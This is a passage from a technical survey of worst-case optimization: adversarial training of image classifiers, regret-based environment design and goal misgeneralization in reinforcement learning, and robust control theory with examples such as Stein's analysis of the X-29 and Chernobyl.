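$$F(z)^\top(z-z^*)\ge\rho\,\|F(z)\|^2\quad\text{for every } z$$

If ρ = 0, a step against *F* never points away from *z*\*. A negative ρ lets it point away by a limited amount. An extragradient variant converges when ρ is above −1/(2*L*), while earlier work required ρ to be at least −1/(8*L*). It computes two gradients per step, and a version with adaptive steps adds one eigenvalue calculation. In a two-variable example where an earlier variant ends in a cycle, the adaptive version reaches the solution. But this condition is hard to check for a large network's loss, so the guarantee offers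 little practical assurance there.

### Adversarial training as Madry described it

Aleksander Madry and colleagues set out the standard form of adversarial training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They minimize the objective given earlier, in which every training example can move by up to a radius *r*. For each batch of examples, training works as follows:

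1. Start from a random point within the radius of each example.
2. Move every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the result is outside the permitted set, move it back to the nearest permitted point. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Update the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered examples.

This search is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it increases the loss. On CIFAR-10, each colour value could change by up to 8 levels out of 255, and the search took seven steps of 2 levels. Each weight update therefore needs eight gradient computations instead of one.

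The envelope theorem, in a version due to John Danskin, justifies the last step. Suppose *y*\* is the only worst case for decision *x*. Then

$$\nabla\Phi(x)=\nabla_x f(x,y^*)$$

The developer can therefore treat the altered examples as fixed while updating the weights, for the same reason as in Sinha and colleagues' method.

When several worst cases tie, a gradient step based on only one of them can increase the worst-case loss. For example, let the worst-case loss Φ be the larger of *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ and *x*₁ − 2*x*₂, which are both 0 at the origin. The gradient of the first is (1, 2), so a gradient descent step of size *t* on it moves to (−*t*, −2*t*). This lowers the first to −5*t* but raises the second to 3*t*, so Φ rises from 0 to 3*t*.

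Adversarial training is more stable than training a GAN, or training an agent on environments from a learned generator, because the attack starts again for every batch and there is no second network that must keep pace with the first. Jin and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges if the search always comes within ε of the true inner maximum, in the sense that the average squared slope of a smoothed version of Φ falls towards a floor proportional to ε. The accuracy of the search therefore limits the quality of the result. Madry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times around individual examples and found that the peaks had similar losses. This is encouraging evidence that the search comes close to the maximum, though gradient searches can all miss the same higher peak.

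### When the search misses the worst input

Any altered input that a search finds has a loss no greater than the true maximum, so the measured worst-case loss is a lower bound on that maximum. The dual problems in the earlier sections give upper bounds, which can serve as certificates.

Training widens the gap between the measured loss and the true worst-case loss, because the network with the lowest measured loss may be one on which the search for the worst case fails. This resembles the optimizer's curse.

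The effect is strongest with a single-step attack, which moves each pixel by the full radius at once. Suppose an alteration of size δ, between 0 and 1, gives a loss of 0.1 + 4δ(1 − δ). The slope at 0 is positive, so a single step goes to δ = 1, where the loss is 0.1. The worst alteration is δ = 0.5, with a loss of 1.1, and a search with steps of 0.25 finds it. Training can lower the loss under a single-step attack by making the loss curve in this way, without making the network more robust.

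Madry and colleagues reported these accuracies for their larger CIFAR-10 network, in percent:

| Training | Unaltered images | Single-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Single-step attack | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Multi-step attack | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The network trained on single-step attacks looked almost perfectly robust to them but misclassified every image under the stronger attack. It was also more accurate on images altered by single-step attacks than on unaltered ones, a sign that the alterations had started to reveal the correct label. The other network's 45.8% is only an upper limit on its accuracy against the worst case, since a better attack could lower it.

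Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020). They found that a network's accuracy against multi-step attacks can rise for a while, then collapse to about zero within roughly one pass through the training data, while its accuracy against single-step attacks stays high. When they started the single attack step from a random point and stopped training before the collapse, they reached 45% accuracy against multi-step attacks on CIFAR-10 after six minutes of training.

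Developers who use single-step attacks therefore test the network against a multi-step attack during training and return to an earlier version if its accuracy drops. In 2020, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion proposed penalizing the network if the gradient changes direction within the permitted set, so that a single step stays close to the true worst case. Developers with enough computing power use several attack steps with random starting points.

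None of these measures proves that training has found the min-max solution. In practice, developers train for a fixed number of passes, keep the version that does best on held-out examples under attack, and test it again with stronger attacks than the ones used in training. Adversarial training of language models needs a different way to search for attacks, because text is made of discrete tokens that can't be adjusted by small amounts as pixels can.

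## Should an agent guard against its worst result or its worst regret?

In adversarial training, the adversary alters one input at a time. An agent that acts over many steps, such as a robot or a game-playing program, can also fail because its surroundings differ from the ones it trained in. Reinforcement learning trains such an agent by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, acts and receives a number called a reward. Its return is the sum of these rewards, usually with later rewards given less weight. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average return.

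### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, the available actions, the rewards and the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action. Developers often have to estimate these probabilities. In a robust Markov decision process, an ambiguity set 𝒫(*s*, *a*) replaces the estimate for each state *s* and action *a*, and the agent maximizes its worst expected return. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the basic theory in 2005. The best worst-case return from each state satisfies

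$$V(s)=\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

where *r* is the reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. A computer can start with any guess for *V* and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle.

This equation assumes rectangularity, meaning the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state and action independently. Suppose a robot must cross two patches of floor, exactly one of which is icy, and it falls on ice half the time. Its chance of crossing without falling is 1/2. A rectangular set that allows ice on either patch must also allow it on both, which lowers the worst-case chance to 1/4. The box in the lorry example was too cautious for the same reason. But without rectangularity, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general.

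Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that research on robust Markov decision processes often deals with errors in an estimated model. Developers who want an agent to cope with unfamiliar surroundings need a much wider set of possible environments, and the worst return over such a set becomes a poor guide.

### Impossible mazes

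A level is one complete configuration of an environment, such as the positions of the walls, start and goal in a maze. The most common way to train an agent on varied levels is domain randomization, in which the developer draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that the developer specify only which features can vary and let an algorithm choose the levels.

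If that algorithm looks for the level with the lowest return, it will wall off the goal. Every policy scores zero in a sealed maze, so the agent learns nothing from it. Regret is also zero there, because even the best policy scores zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by sealing the maze. Training against this adversary applies Savage's criterion to policies instead of single decisions.

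Dennis and colleagues illustrate the difference with two policies and two levels:

| Policy | Return on level 1 | Return on level 2 | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Nobody can succeed on level 2, yet the worst-return rule chooses A to avoid losing 1 there, and gives up 100 on level 1.

Maximizing average return can also lead to a bad choice. Another of their examples has five levels, and a return of at least 75 counts as success. One policy scores 75 on every level. Each of five others scores 0 on a different level and 100 on the rest. Whatever probabilities the developer gives the levels, at least one of these five averages 80 or more, so maximizing the average never picks the policy that always succeeds. That policy's largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

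Dennis and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the lowest successful return exceeds the highest failing return by a gap larger than the spread of returns within either class, and suppose some policy succeeds on every solvable level. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, whereas failing a solvable level gives a regret of at least the gap. Any policy with the lowest worst-case regret must therefore succeed on every solvable level.

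A designer who cares more about damage than about missed opportunities has a reason to prefer the worst return over the worst regret as a criterion, provided that the set excludes cases where every policy does equally badly. If B's return on level 2 were −90 instead of −1, its largest regret would be 90, still below A's 100, so minimizing the largest regret would mean accepting a loss of 90 to avoid missing a gain of 100. That is sensible in a maze but not for a robot that could injure someone.

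### A generator and two agents

To compute regret, the developer needs the best possible return on each level, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three neural networks: a generator that builds levels, a protagonist that the developer wants to make robust, and an antagonist that works with the generator. Each round of training works as follows:

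1. The generator builds a level.
2. Both agents play the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's mean return.
4. The generator's update makes levels with high estimated regret more likely. The antagonist learns to raise the estimate, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

If the antagonist's returns are 0, 0.6 and 0.8 and the protagonist's are 0, 0.3 and 0, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If neither agent can reach the goal, the estimate is 0.

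The estimate also favours levels that are only slightly too hard for the protagonist. In the maze experiments, an agent that reaches the goal in *M* steps, out of a limit of *T*, receives a reward of 1 − 0.9*M*/*T*. With a limit of 250 steps, the antagonist receives 0.91 on a maze it solves in 25 steps and 0.55 on one that takes 125. If the protagonist fails both, the shorter maze has the higher regret. Once the protagonist can solve short mazes, the generator has to build longer ones to produce any regret.

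PAIRED's guarantee applies at a Nash equilibrium where the generator and the antagonist are also jointly optimal, meaning that they could not raise the regret even by changing their strategies together. They then act as a single player against the protagonist in a zero-sum game, so by the minimax theorem the protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret.

Without joint optimality, the guarantee is much weaker. At any equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, because it could copy the antagonist. But suppose both agents can solve only short mazes and the generator builds only those. The generator gains nothing by building a long maze, since both agents would fail, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve long mazes, since it never sees one. This is an equilibrium, although the protagonist may have large regret on long mazes.

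Dennis and colleagues tested two variants of PAIRED without a fixed antagonist. On each level, the antagonist was the best agent in a population in one variant and the better of two agents in the other. Agents trained with either variant solved simpler mazes than those trained with the original PAIRED and did worse on new mazes. They still did better than agents trained with domain randomization or with an adversary that minimized the return.

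### How well PAIRED works

In the main experiment, the generator placed the start, the goal and up to 50 walls in a grid with 13 × 13 free squares. The agents saw only a 5 × 5 area. Dennis and colleagues then tested the protagonist on mazes they had designed by hand. The table gives the success rates on the two hardest mazes, from 10 trials for each of five training runs.

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
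|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |
| Adversary that minimizes the return | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

They also trained a simulated one-legged robot while an adversary applied forces to its joints. The adversary that minimized the robot's return made the task impossible once it could apply its full strength, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible, and the resulting policy coped better with changes in mass and friction.

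PAIRED is still difficult to train because its generator gets a single reward after placing dozens of objects, while both agents keep changing. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) show that the generator can settle too early on a narrow range of levels, and that the protagonist can fall behind and never recover. In a car-racing task, the generator switched to very simple tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not. After five million training steps, the protagonist still could not drive around a simple round track.

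The remedies were a bonus for varied choices, which keeps all three networks exploring, and a training term that makes the protagonist imitate the antagonist. On 12 test mazes, after training with only 25 walls, plain PAIRED had a 24% success rate. The bonus alone raised this to 45%, and the bonus and imitation together raised it to 59%. Imitation alone lowered it from 24% to 18%. A simpler method without a learned generator had a 64% success rate, within the margin of error of the best PAIRED version.

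### Replaying random levels

That simpler method, robust prioritized level replay (robust PLR), keeps a buffer of levels with high estimated regret and alternates between two kinds of step. In one, it draws new random levels, estimates the agent's regret on them without training, and adds those with the highest estimates to the buffer. In the other, it trains the agent on levels from the buffer and updates their estimates. The buffer replaces the generator, so the method avoids training a network to build levels, which is difficult.

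ACCEL adds a third kind of step, which makes small random changes to levels from the buffer and keeps the altered versions with high regret. A maze can therefore become harder one wall at a time. But both methods depend on random sampling. If one random level in 100,000 has the feature that matters, 10,000 draws have only about a 10% chance of including such a level.

### When some regret cannot be reduced

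Regret is a useful training signal because high regret usually means the agent can still improve. Beukman and colleagues show that regret can stay high even when the agent cannot improve, because it lacks information. In their example, the goal is at one end of a T-shaped corridor, and the agent cannot see which. It earns 1 at the correct end and −1 at the other. The agent can only guess, which earns 0 on average, while a policy given the goal's location would earn 1. The agent's average regret therefore never falls below 1, however long it trains.

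The other levels are ordinary mazes worth at most 0.9, so their regret is also at most 0.9. At equilibrium, the adversary samples each of the two T-shaped corridors half the time and never produces an ordinary maze. Every policy that guesses in the corridors has a largest regret of 1, whether or not it can solve ordinary mazes, so minimizing the largest regret does not favour the more capable agent.

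Their refinement breaks such ties in rounds. The first round finds a policy with the lowest worst-case regret. The next fixes the policy's behaviour in every situation that could arise on the levels the adversary used, and minimizes the worst regret over the remaining levels. The rounds continue until they cover every level. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round preserves the regret on the earlier levels and never raises the worst regret on the rest. Iancu and Trichakis's remedy for wasteful robust plans breaks ties in much the same way.

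ReMiDi, an algorithm based on this idea, was compared with robust PLR in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. On some levels the agent could see which lever was correct. On the others it had to guess, and the rewards were 10 times as large. Neither method did better than chance when guessing, as expected. When the correct lever was visible, ReMiDi always chose it, while robust PLR failed because it had hardly ever trained on those levels.

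In a simulated robotics test, some levels required an arbitrary action that the robot could not know. Robust PLR trained mostly on those levels and scored −50 at walking with a four-legged body, while ReMiDi scored 257.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to show the problem and gave the algorithms the exact regret. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual regret estimates are inaccurate. ReMiDi also requires knowing which situations can arise on which levels, which is often impractical. The result matters most for large, varied sets of levels, where some are likely to hide information the agent needs.

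### Estimating the best possible return

Replay methods have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's own attempts. Two estimates are common:

- **Maximum Monte Carlo** takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level and subtracts the return it currently expects.
- **Positive value loss** measures how far the outcomes exceeded the agent's expectations, and counts any shortfall as zero.

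Both estimates can be too low for solvable levels that the agent has never solved. Suppose a policy exists that would earn 1 on a level, but the agent has earned 0 on every attempt and expects 0. The true regret is 1, but both estimates are 0, as they are for a sealed maze. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two estimates therefore favour levels that the agent already solves often.

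They propose an estimate based on promising positions that the agent later wasted. Let *V*(*s*) be the return that the current policy can expect from state *s*. In an environment without chance, a policy could repeat the agent's first *t* actions and then continue as the current policy does, so the best possible return is at least as high as the return from doing that. Therefore

$$\text{regret}\;\ge\;\max_t\Big[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^t V(s_t)\Big]-V(s_0)$$

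If the expected return during an attempt rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and then falls to 0, with no discounting and no reward along the way, the regret is at least 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The bound depends on accurate values, and a learned *V* may be too high, which would give unsolvable levels a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, so part of the original problem remains.

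The test used mazes where the agent sometimes has to find a key and open a locked door. Very few random mazes require the key. Robust PLR did extremely poorly with the two common estimates of regret and much better with the new one. But when the training mazes grew from 13 × 13 to 17 × 17 and 21 × 21, even the improved replay methods did much worse than a learned generator that builds each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it. That generator took about four times as long to train.

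*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) estimates regret by adding a second term to positive value loss, based on how badly a learned model predicts what will happen next in the level. It also favours levels whose use in training has coincided with falling difficulty on other levels. After 10,000 updates it solved more test mazes than ACCEL did after 20,000, in about half the time (13.8 hours compared with 26.6). The prediction error is an indirect measure of regret, because a level with random events would keep a high error even if the agent already played it as well as possible.

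### Learning the wrong goal

Choosing levels by regret may also help with goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in new surroundings but pursues a goal the developer did not intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so the proxy goal of going to that corner leads to the same behaviour as the true goal on almost every level. The photographs of birds posed a similar problem, since a model could rely on the background instead of the bird.

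The setup has two kinds of levels. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. On a *C*-distinguishing level, some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than *C* short of the best true return. A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are *C*-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The agent can observe the whole level, and returns lie between 0 and 1.

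Training never finds the exact optimum, so both theorems consider policies within ε of it. The first covers training for the highest average return. If α is at most ε, at least one policy within ε of the best training average is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and its true return there is more than β*C* below the best possible. This is because a policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α.

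With α = ε = 1%, β = 1 and *C* = 0.5, a mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy can be nearly optimal in training, but it doesn't show that training will produce one.

The second theorem covers training for the lowest worst-case regret. Any policy within ε of that minimum has a true return in deployment within ε of the best possible, whatever the mixture of levels. Because the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal on every level, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of it therefore has a regret of at most ε on each level, and hence on any mixture of them.

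If the adversary only approximately maximizes regret, the bound weakens in proportion to the adversary's error. If the agent cannot see the whole level, the bound also has to allow for regret that no policy can avoid. In the T-shaped corridors, that regret is 1, which would make the guarantee nearly useless.

ε limits different quantities in the two theorems. For average return, it limits the average shortfall in training. For regret, it limits the shortfall on the worst level, which is much harder to achieve, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a practical algorithm will do so.

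### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze. They varied the share of training levels that were distinguishing from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and measured the return on distinguishing levels only. The last column gives the approximate share at which domain randomization stopped misgeneralizing.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
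|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still earned high returns on ordinary levels and scored well on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn.

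The regret-based methods were robust PLR and ACCEL, each with two estimates of regret. The sample-based estimate was the highest return achieved on a level minus the agent's current average. The exact estimate replaced the highest achieved return with the true maximum, which a program computed by solving the maze.

In Cheese in the Corner, all four combinations generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact maximum returns generalized correctly in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. This is the strongest result in the study, but the exact maximum is available only because a program can solve these small mazes, and no such program exists for most tasks that would justify reinforcement learning.

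ACCEL with the sample-based estimate did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. An agent rarely earns a high return by chance on a level with few chests, so the highest recorded return is too low, and so is the estimated regret. The adversary then fails to concentrate on the levels that would correct the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to improve as systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding rare situations with high regret. In Keys and Chests, however, the biased estimate hurt ACCEL, which has the more flexible adversary, more than it hurt robust PLR.

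These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the developer can train the agent on distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's random changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so it could not find any when their share was zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed changes that could create them, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even then. The developer does not have to know the proxy goal in advance, but the simulator must be able to produce situations where that goal fails.

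The second assumption is that the reward is correct on those levels. If the reward program in Cheese in the Corner credited the mouse for reaching the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, a mouse that went to the corner and ignored the cheese would have no measured regret, and the adversary would have no reason to choose that level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases, and suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain there.

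## What do worst-case guarantees in control engineering cover?

Control engineers, who design the automatic systems that steer aircraft and regulate power plants, can sometimes prove that a controller works for every machine in an uncertainty set. By contrast, researchers usually test a trained agent on a sample of new environments and report how often it succeeds.

### Feedback on an unstable system

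A feedback controller keeps measuring a system and acts on the difference between the measurement and a target, as a thermostat does. Engineers call the system under control the plant. According to Åström's *The Feedback Amplifier*, feedback can make a system insensitive to disturbances, make good systems from bad components and stabilize an unstable system. A plant is stable if small deviations from the target die out, like the swings of a hanging pendulum, and unstable if they grow, like the tilt of a broomstick balanced on a palm.

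Suppose a deviation *y* grows at a rate equal to its own size, and the controller can push against it with an effort *u*:

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=y+u$$

Engineers write this plant as 1/(*s* − 1). The 1 in the denominator is the growth rate, which they call an unstable pole. If the controller applies *u* = −*ky*, the deviation *y* changes at the rate −(*k* − 1)*y*, so it shrinks whenever the gain *k* is above 1.

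Now suppose that the engineer overestimated the actuator's strength, and each push has only a fraction 1 − *e* of its intended effect. The deviation still shrinks if *k*(1 − *e*) is above 1, so the controller tolerates any shortfall *e* below (*k* − 1)/*k*. This limit is 50% at *k* = 2 and 90% at *k* = 10. No gain tolerates a shortfall of 100%, because the deviation grows when the actuator does nothing.

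### Optimal controllers without a margin

The leading design method of the 1960s was linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control. It assumes the plant obeys known linear equations with normally distributed noise, and minimizes the average of a quadratic cost. One part of the controller estimates the plant's state from noisy measurements, and the other multiplies that estimate by fixed gains. Bernhardsson and Åström note in *Control System Design* that engineers used LQG for the space program and aircraft, where they often had good models.

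The second part, the regulator, is robust on its own. If it receives the exact state, the plant stays stable when the actuator has any strength above half of what the model assumes. Doyle (1978), *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that no such margin is guaranteed when the controller has to rely on estimates of the state.

His counterexample is a small unstable plant with two design settings, the penalty on deviations, *q*, and the assumed strength of the noise, σ. Let *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ). The controlled system becomes unstable if the actuator is stronger than the model assumes by a fraction of 1/(*df*) or more. That fraction is 5.6% with both settings at 1 and about 0.01% with both at 10,000. Engineers had often raised such settings because they believed this made a design less sensitive.

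Doyle's counterexample resembles the fragile linear programs from NETLIB, whose optimal solutions failed when coefficients changed by 0.01%. LQG allows for random noise but treats the plant's equations as exact, so it solves a nominal problem. One counterexample rules out a guarantee that covers all LQG designs, but it does not show that most are fragile. Doyle concluded that engineers have to test the margins of each design.

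### The small-gain theorem

Robust control replaces the exact model with a model plus an error of limited size. To measure that size, engineers use sine waves. A stable linear system that receives a sine wave eventually produces another of the same frequency, with a different height and timing. The ratio of the two heights is the amplification at that frequency. The H-infinity norm is the largest amplification over all frequencies:

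$$\|M\|_\infty=\max_\omega |M(j\omega)|$$

Here *M* is the system, ω is the frequency in radians per second and *j* is the square root of −1.

Let *M* represent what the engineer knows about the plant and its controller, and let Δ be the unknown error, which forms a loop with *M*. NASA's workshop slides *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025) give the small-gain theorem. If *M* is stable and its norm is at most 1/*m*, the loop is stable for every stable linear error with a norm below *m*. If the norm of *M* is above 1/*m*, at least one such error makes the loop unstable, so the margin is exactly 1/‖*M*‖∞.

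The first part holds because a wave of any frequency shrinks on each trip around the loop, so nothing can build up. For the second part, suppose *M* amplifies some frequency by more than 1/*m*. Some error in the uncertainty set can then return a wave of that frequency to its starting point with the same height and timing, so the oscillation never dies out. Engineers can construct this error and test it in a detailed simulation. A single number is enough to solve the inner maximization, even though the uncertainty set has infinitely many members.

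For relative errors in the plant 1/(*s* − 1), the amplification of *M* is *k*/√(ω² + (*k* − 1)²). It is largest at ω = 0, where it equals *k*/(*k* − 1), so the margin is again (*k* − 1)/*k*, but it now also covers errors that vary with frequency.

Model error is a reason not to choose the highest possible gain. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese explain in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that models are commonly accurate at low frequencies and get worse at high ones, where they leave out small lags and vibrations. If a model omits a delay of 0.2 seconds, for example, the relative error is close to zero at low frequencies but 168% at 10 radians per second.

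| Gain *k* | Error tolerated at every frequency | Amplification at 10 radians per second | Amplification times the delay's error | Longest delay before instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.60 s |
| 10 | 90% | 0.74 | 1.25 | 0.15 s |

With *k* = 2, the product in the fourth column stays below 0.4 at every frequency, so the theorem guarantees that the loop is stable despite the delay. With *k* = 10, the product exceeds 1, and the delay does make the loop unstable. At the higher gain, the loop tolerates more error in the actuator's strength but less in its timing.

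Engineers therefore let the permitted error grow with frequency. In one NASA example, a controller tolerates 3.3 times the assumed error. A controller about five times faster looks sound on the nominal model, but an error 70% of the permitted size makes it unstable.

### Errors of known form

The guarantee covers every member of the set, including members that no real plant resembles. Dahleh and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not use what engineers know about the timing of an error, and that the set contains models of unlimited complexity. Such a set is far too large if only one parameter is uncertain.

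The set can also be too small. The usual sets of relative errors assume that the model's unstable poles are correct, so they exclude a plant whose deviations grow at a rate of 1.2 instead of the modeled 1. Other descriptions of the error can include this plant.

The structure of the errors matters most when they enter in several places. Suppose a plant has two channels, and a signal becomes ten times larger as it passes from the second into the first, while nothing passes back. If the error can take any form with a norm up to 0.1, it can link the first channel to the second and close a loop with a total amplification of 1, which destabilizes the plant. But if each error affects only its own channel, there is no loop, and no error of any size destabilizes the plant. The structured singular value accounts for this difference by considering only errors of the allowed form. It is 1 divided by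 the size of the smallest such error that makes the system unstable, or zero if there is none. When each error stays in its own channel, the example has a structured singular value of zero, while its ordinary norm is 10.

### Control as a game against a disturbance

The H-infinity norm also limits the damage from outside disturbances. Let *w* be a disturbance such as wind, and let *z* collect what the engineer wants to keep small, such as deviations and control effort. The energy of a signal is its square added up over time. The norm of the system from *w* to *z* is the square root of the largest possible ratio of their energies, so designing the controller *K* with the lowest norm is a min-max problem:

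$$\min_K\;\max_{w\neq 0}\;\frac{\|z\|}{\|w\|}$$

Engineers usually solve it by fixing a target γ and playing a game over

$$\int_0^\infty\big(|z|^2-\gamma^2|w|^2\big)\,dt$$

The controller minimizes the energy of the error minus γ² times the energy of the disturbance, and the disturbance maximizes it. If the controller can hold this difference at zero or below against every disturbance, the ratio of error to disturbance, each measured by the square root of its energy, never exceeds γ. The engineer then lowers γ until no controller succeeds. The disturbance's penalty is γ² per unit of energy, just as the adversary's penalty in a Wasserstein ball is λ per unit of distance.

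### Stein's conservation law

No design method removes the limits that the plant itself imposes. Gunter Stein, an engineer at Honeywell, made this the subject of a 1989 lecture that appeared in print as *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003). Let *S*(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. Feedback helps where *S* is below 1 and makes matters worse where it is above 1. Hendrik Bode's integral fixes the total:

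$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega=\pi\sum_i p_i$$

The *p*ᵢ are the growth rates of the unstable poles, and the sum is zero for a stable system. Improving rejection at some frequencies must therefore worsen it at others, and the same improvement worsens it more for an unstable plant. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

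The law does not apply to the plant 1/(*s* − 1) because its model has no lag, so *S* can stay at or below 1, as it does when *k* is at least 2. If the actuator has even one short lag, the law applies and *S* rises above 1 at some frequency.

Hardware follows its model only up to some frequency Ω, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, so a designer cannot spread the amplification of disturbances thinly over an endless range of high frequencies, as the theory would allow. The amplification has to fit below Ω, so for a single unstable pole *p* the peak of the sensitivity function *S* is at least exp(π*p*/Ω).

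For a broomstick, *p* is the square root of gravitational acceleration divided by length, and a person's available bandwidth is about 2 cycles per second. The formula gives a peak of at least 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.2 for 30 centimetres and 12 for 10 centimetres, which is why nobody can balance a pencil on a fingertip for long.

The X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, had an unstable pole of 6 radians per second and an available bandwidth of about 40 radians per second. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole. Several teams used automated design tools and learned only late that the aircraft was almost too unstable to control. Military specifications required a phase margin of 45 degrees, which measures how much extra timing error a loop can absorb, but Stein calculated that only about 35 degrees was achievable.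 The aircraft flew under a special exemption and completed 374 test flights without incident.

Actuator limits matter too. If the effort *u* in the first example cannot exceed 1, no controller can recover from a deviation above 1. A prototype of the Saab Gripen, an unstable fighter, crashed on landing in 1989 because of oscillations that pushed its control surfaces to their limits. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second aircraft crashed in 1993 from similar causes before another redesign succeeded.

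At low power, the Chernobyl reactor was unstable because more steam strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. Operating rules prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat. On the night of the accident in 1986, the reactor was running at 200 megawatts, and the operators had switched off several automatic shutdown circuits. When the amount of steam began to increase, the controller inserted the available control rods at full speed, but this was too slow.

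Stein estimates the growth rate at 1.5 to 2 per second, about the same as for a ten-foot broomstick balanced on end. The instability was therefore mild, but the control rods were slow and few. He faults the designers for relying on written rules without reliable hardware to enforce them. The control analysis is his own and, as he says, very simplified.

### Economists and machine learning researchers borrow the game

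In the 1990s and 2000s, economists adapted robust control to people who distrust their own forecasts. *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) models an economy in which both private agents and policy makers recognize that their models are approximations. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) uses the KL divergence to limit how far the true model may lie from the approximate one. It relates the resulting games to Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility and to risk-sensitive control, which penalizes large costs exponentially.

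The KL duality used for reweighting data implies that the risk-sensitive cost is the value of a game in which an adversary picks the distribution and incurs a penalty of θ per unit of divergence. If the noise is normal with variance σ², shifting its mean by *w* gives a divergence of *w*²/(2σ²), so the penalty is proportional to the energy of the disturbance, as in the H-infinity game. When θ is very large, the adversary barely changes the distribution, and with a quadratic cost the problem becomes LQG again. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, treat this connection as well known.

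*Risk ambiguity and misspecification* later brought the same ideas into statistical decision theory. It distinguishes uncertainty about which model in a family is right from concern that all of them are wrong. Economists still have to choose the penalty θ by judgement, whereas engineers can often measure how far a machine departs from its model.

Machine learning researchers adopted the adversary from robust control without the proof of worst-case performance. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats modelling errors as extra forces. Unexpected friction, for example, acts like a force against the direction of motion. The method trains a simulated robot and an adversary that pushes on chosen parts of the robot's body, updating one while holding the other fixed. The limit on the adversary's force plays the role of the radius.

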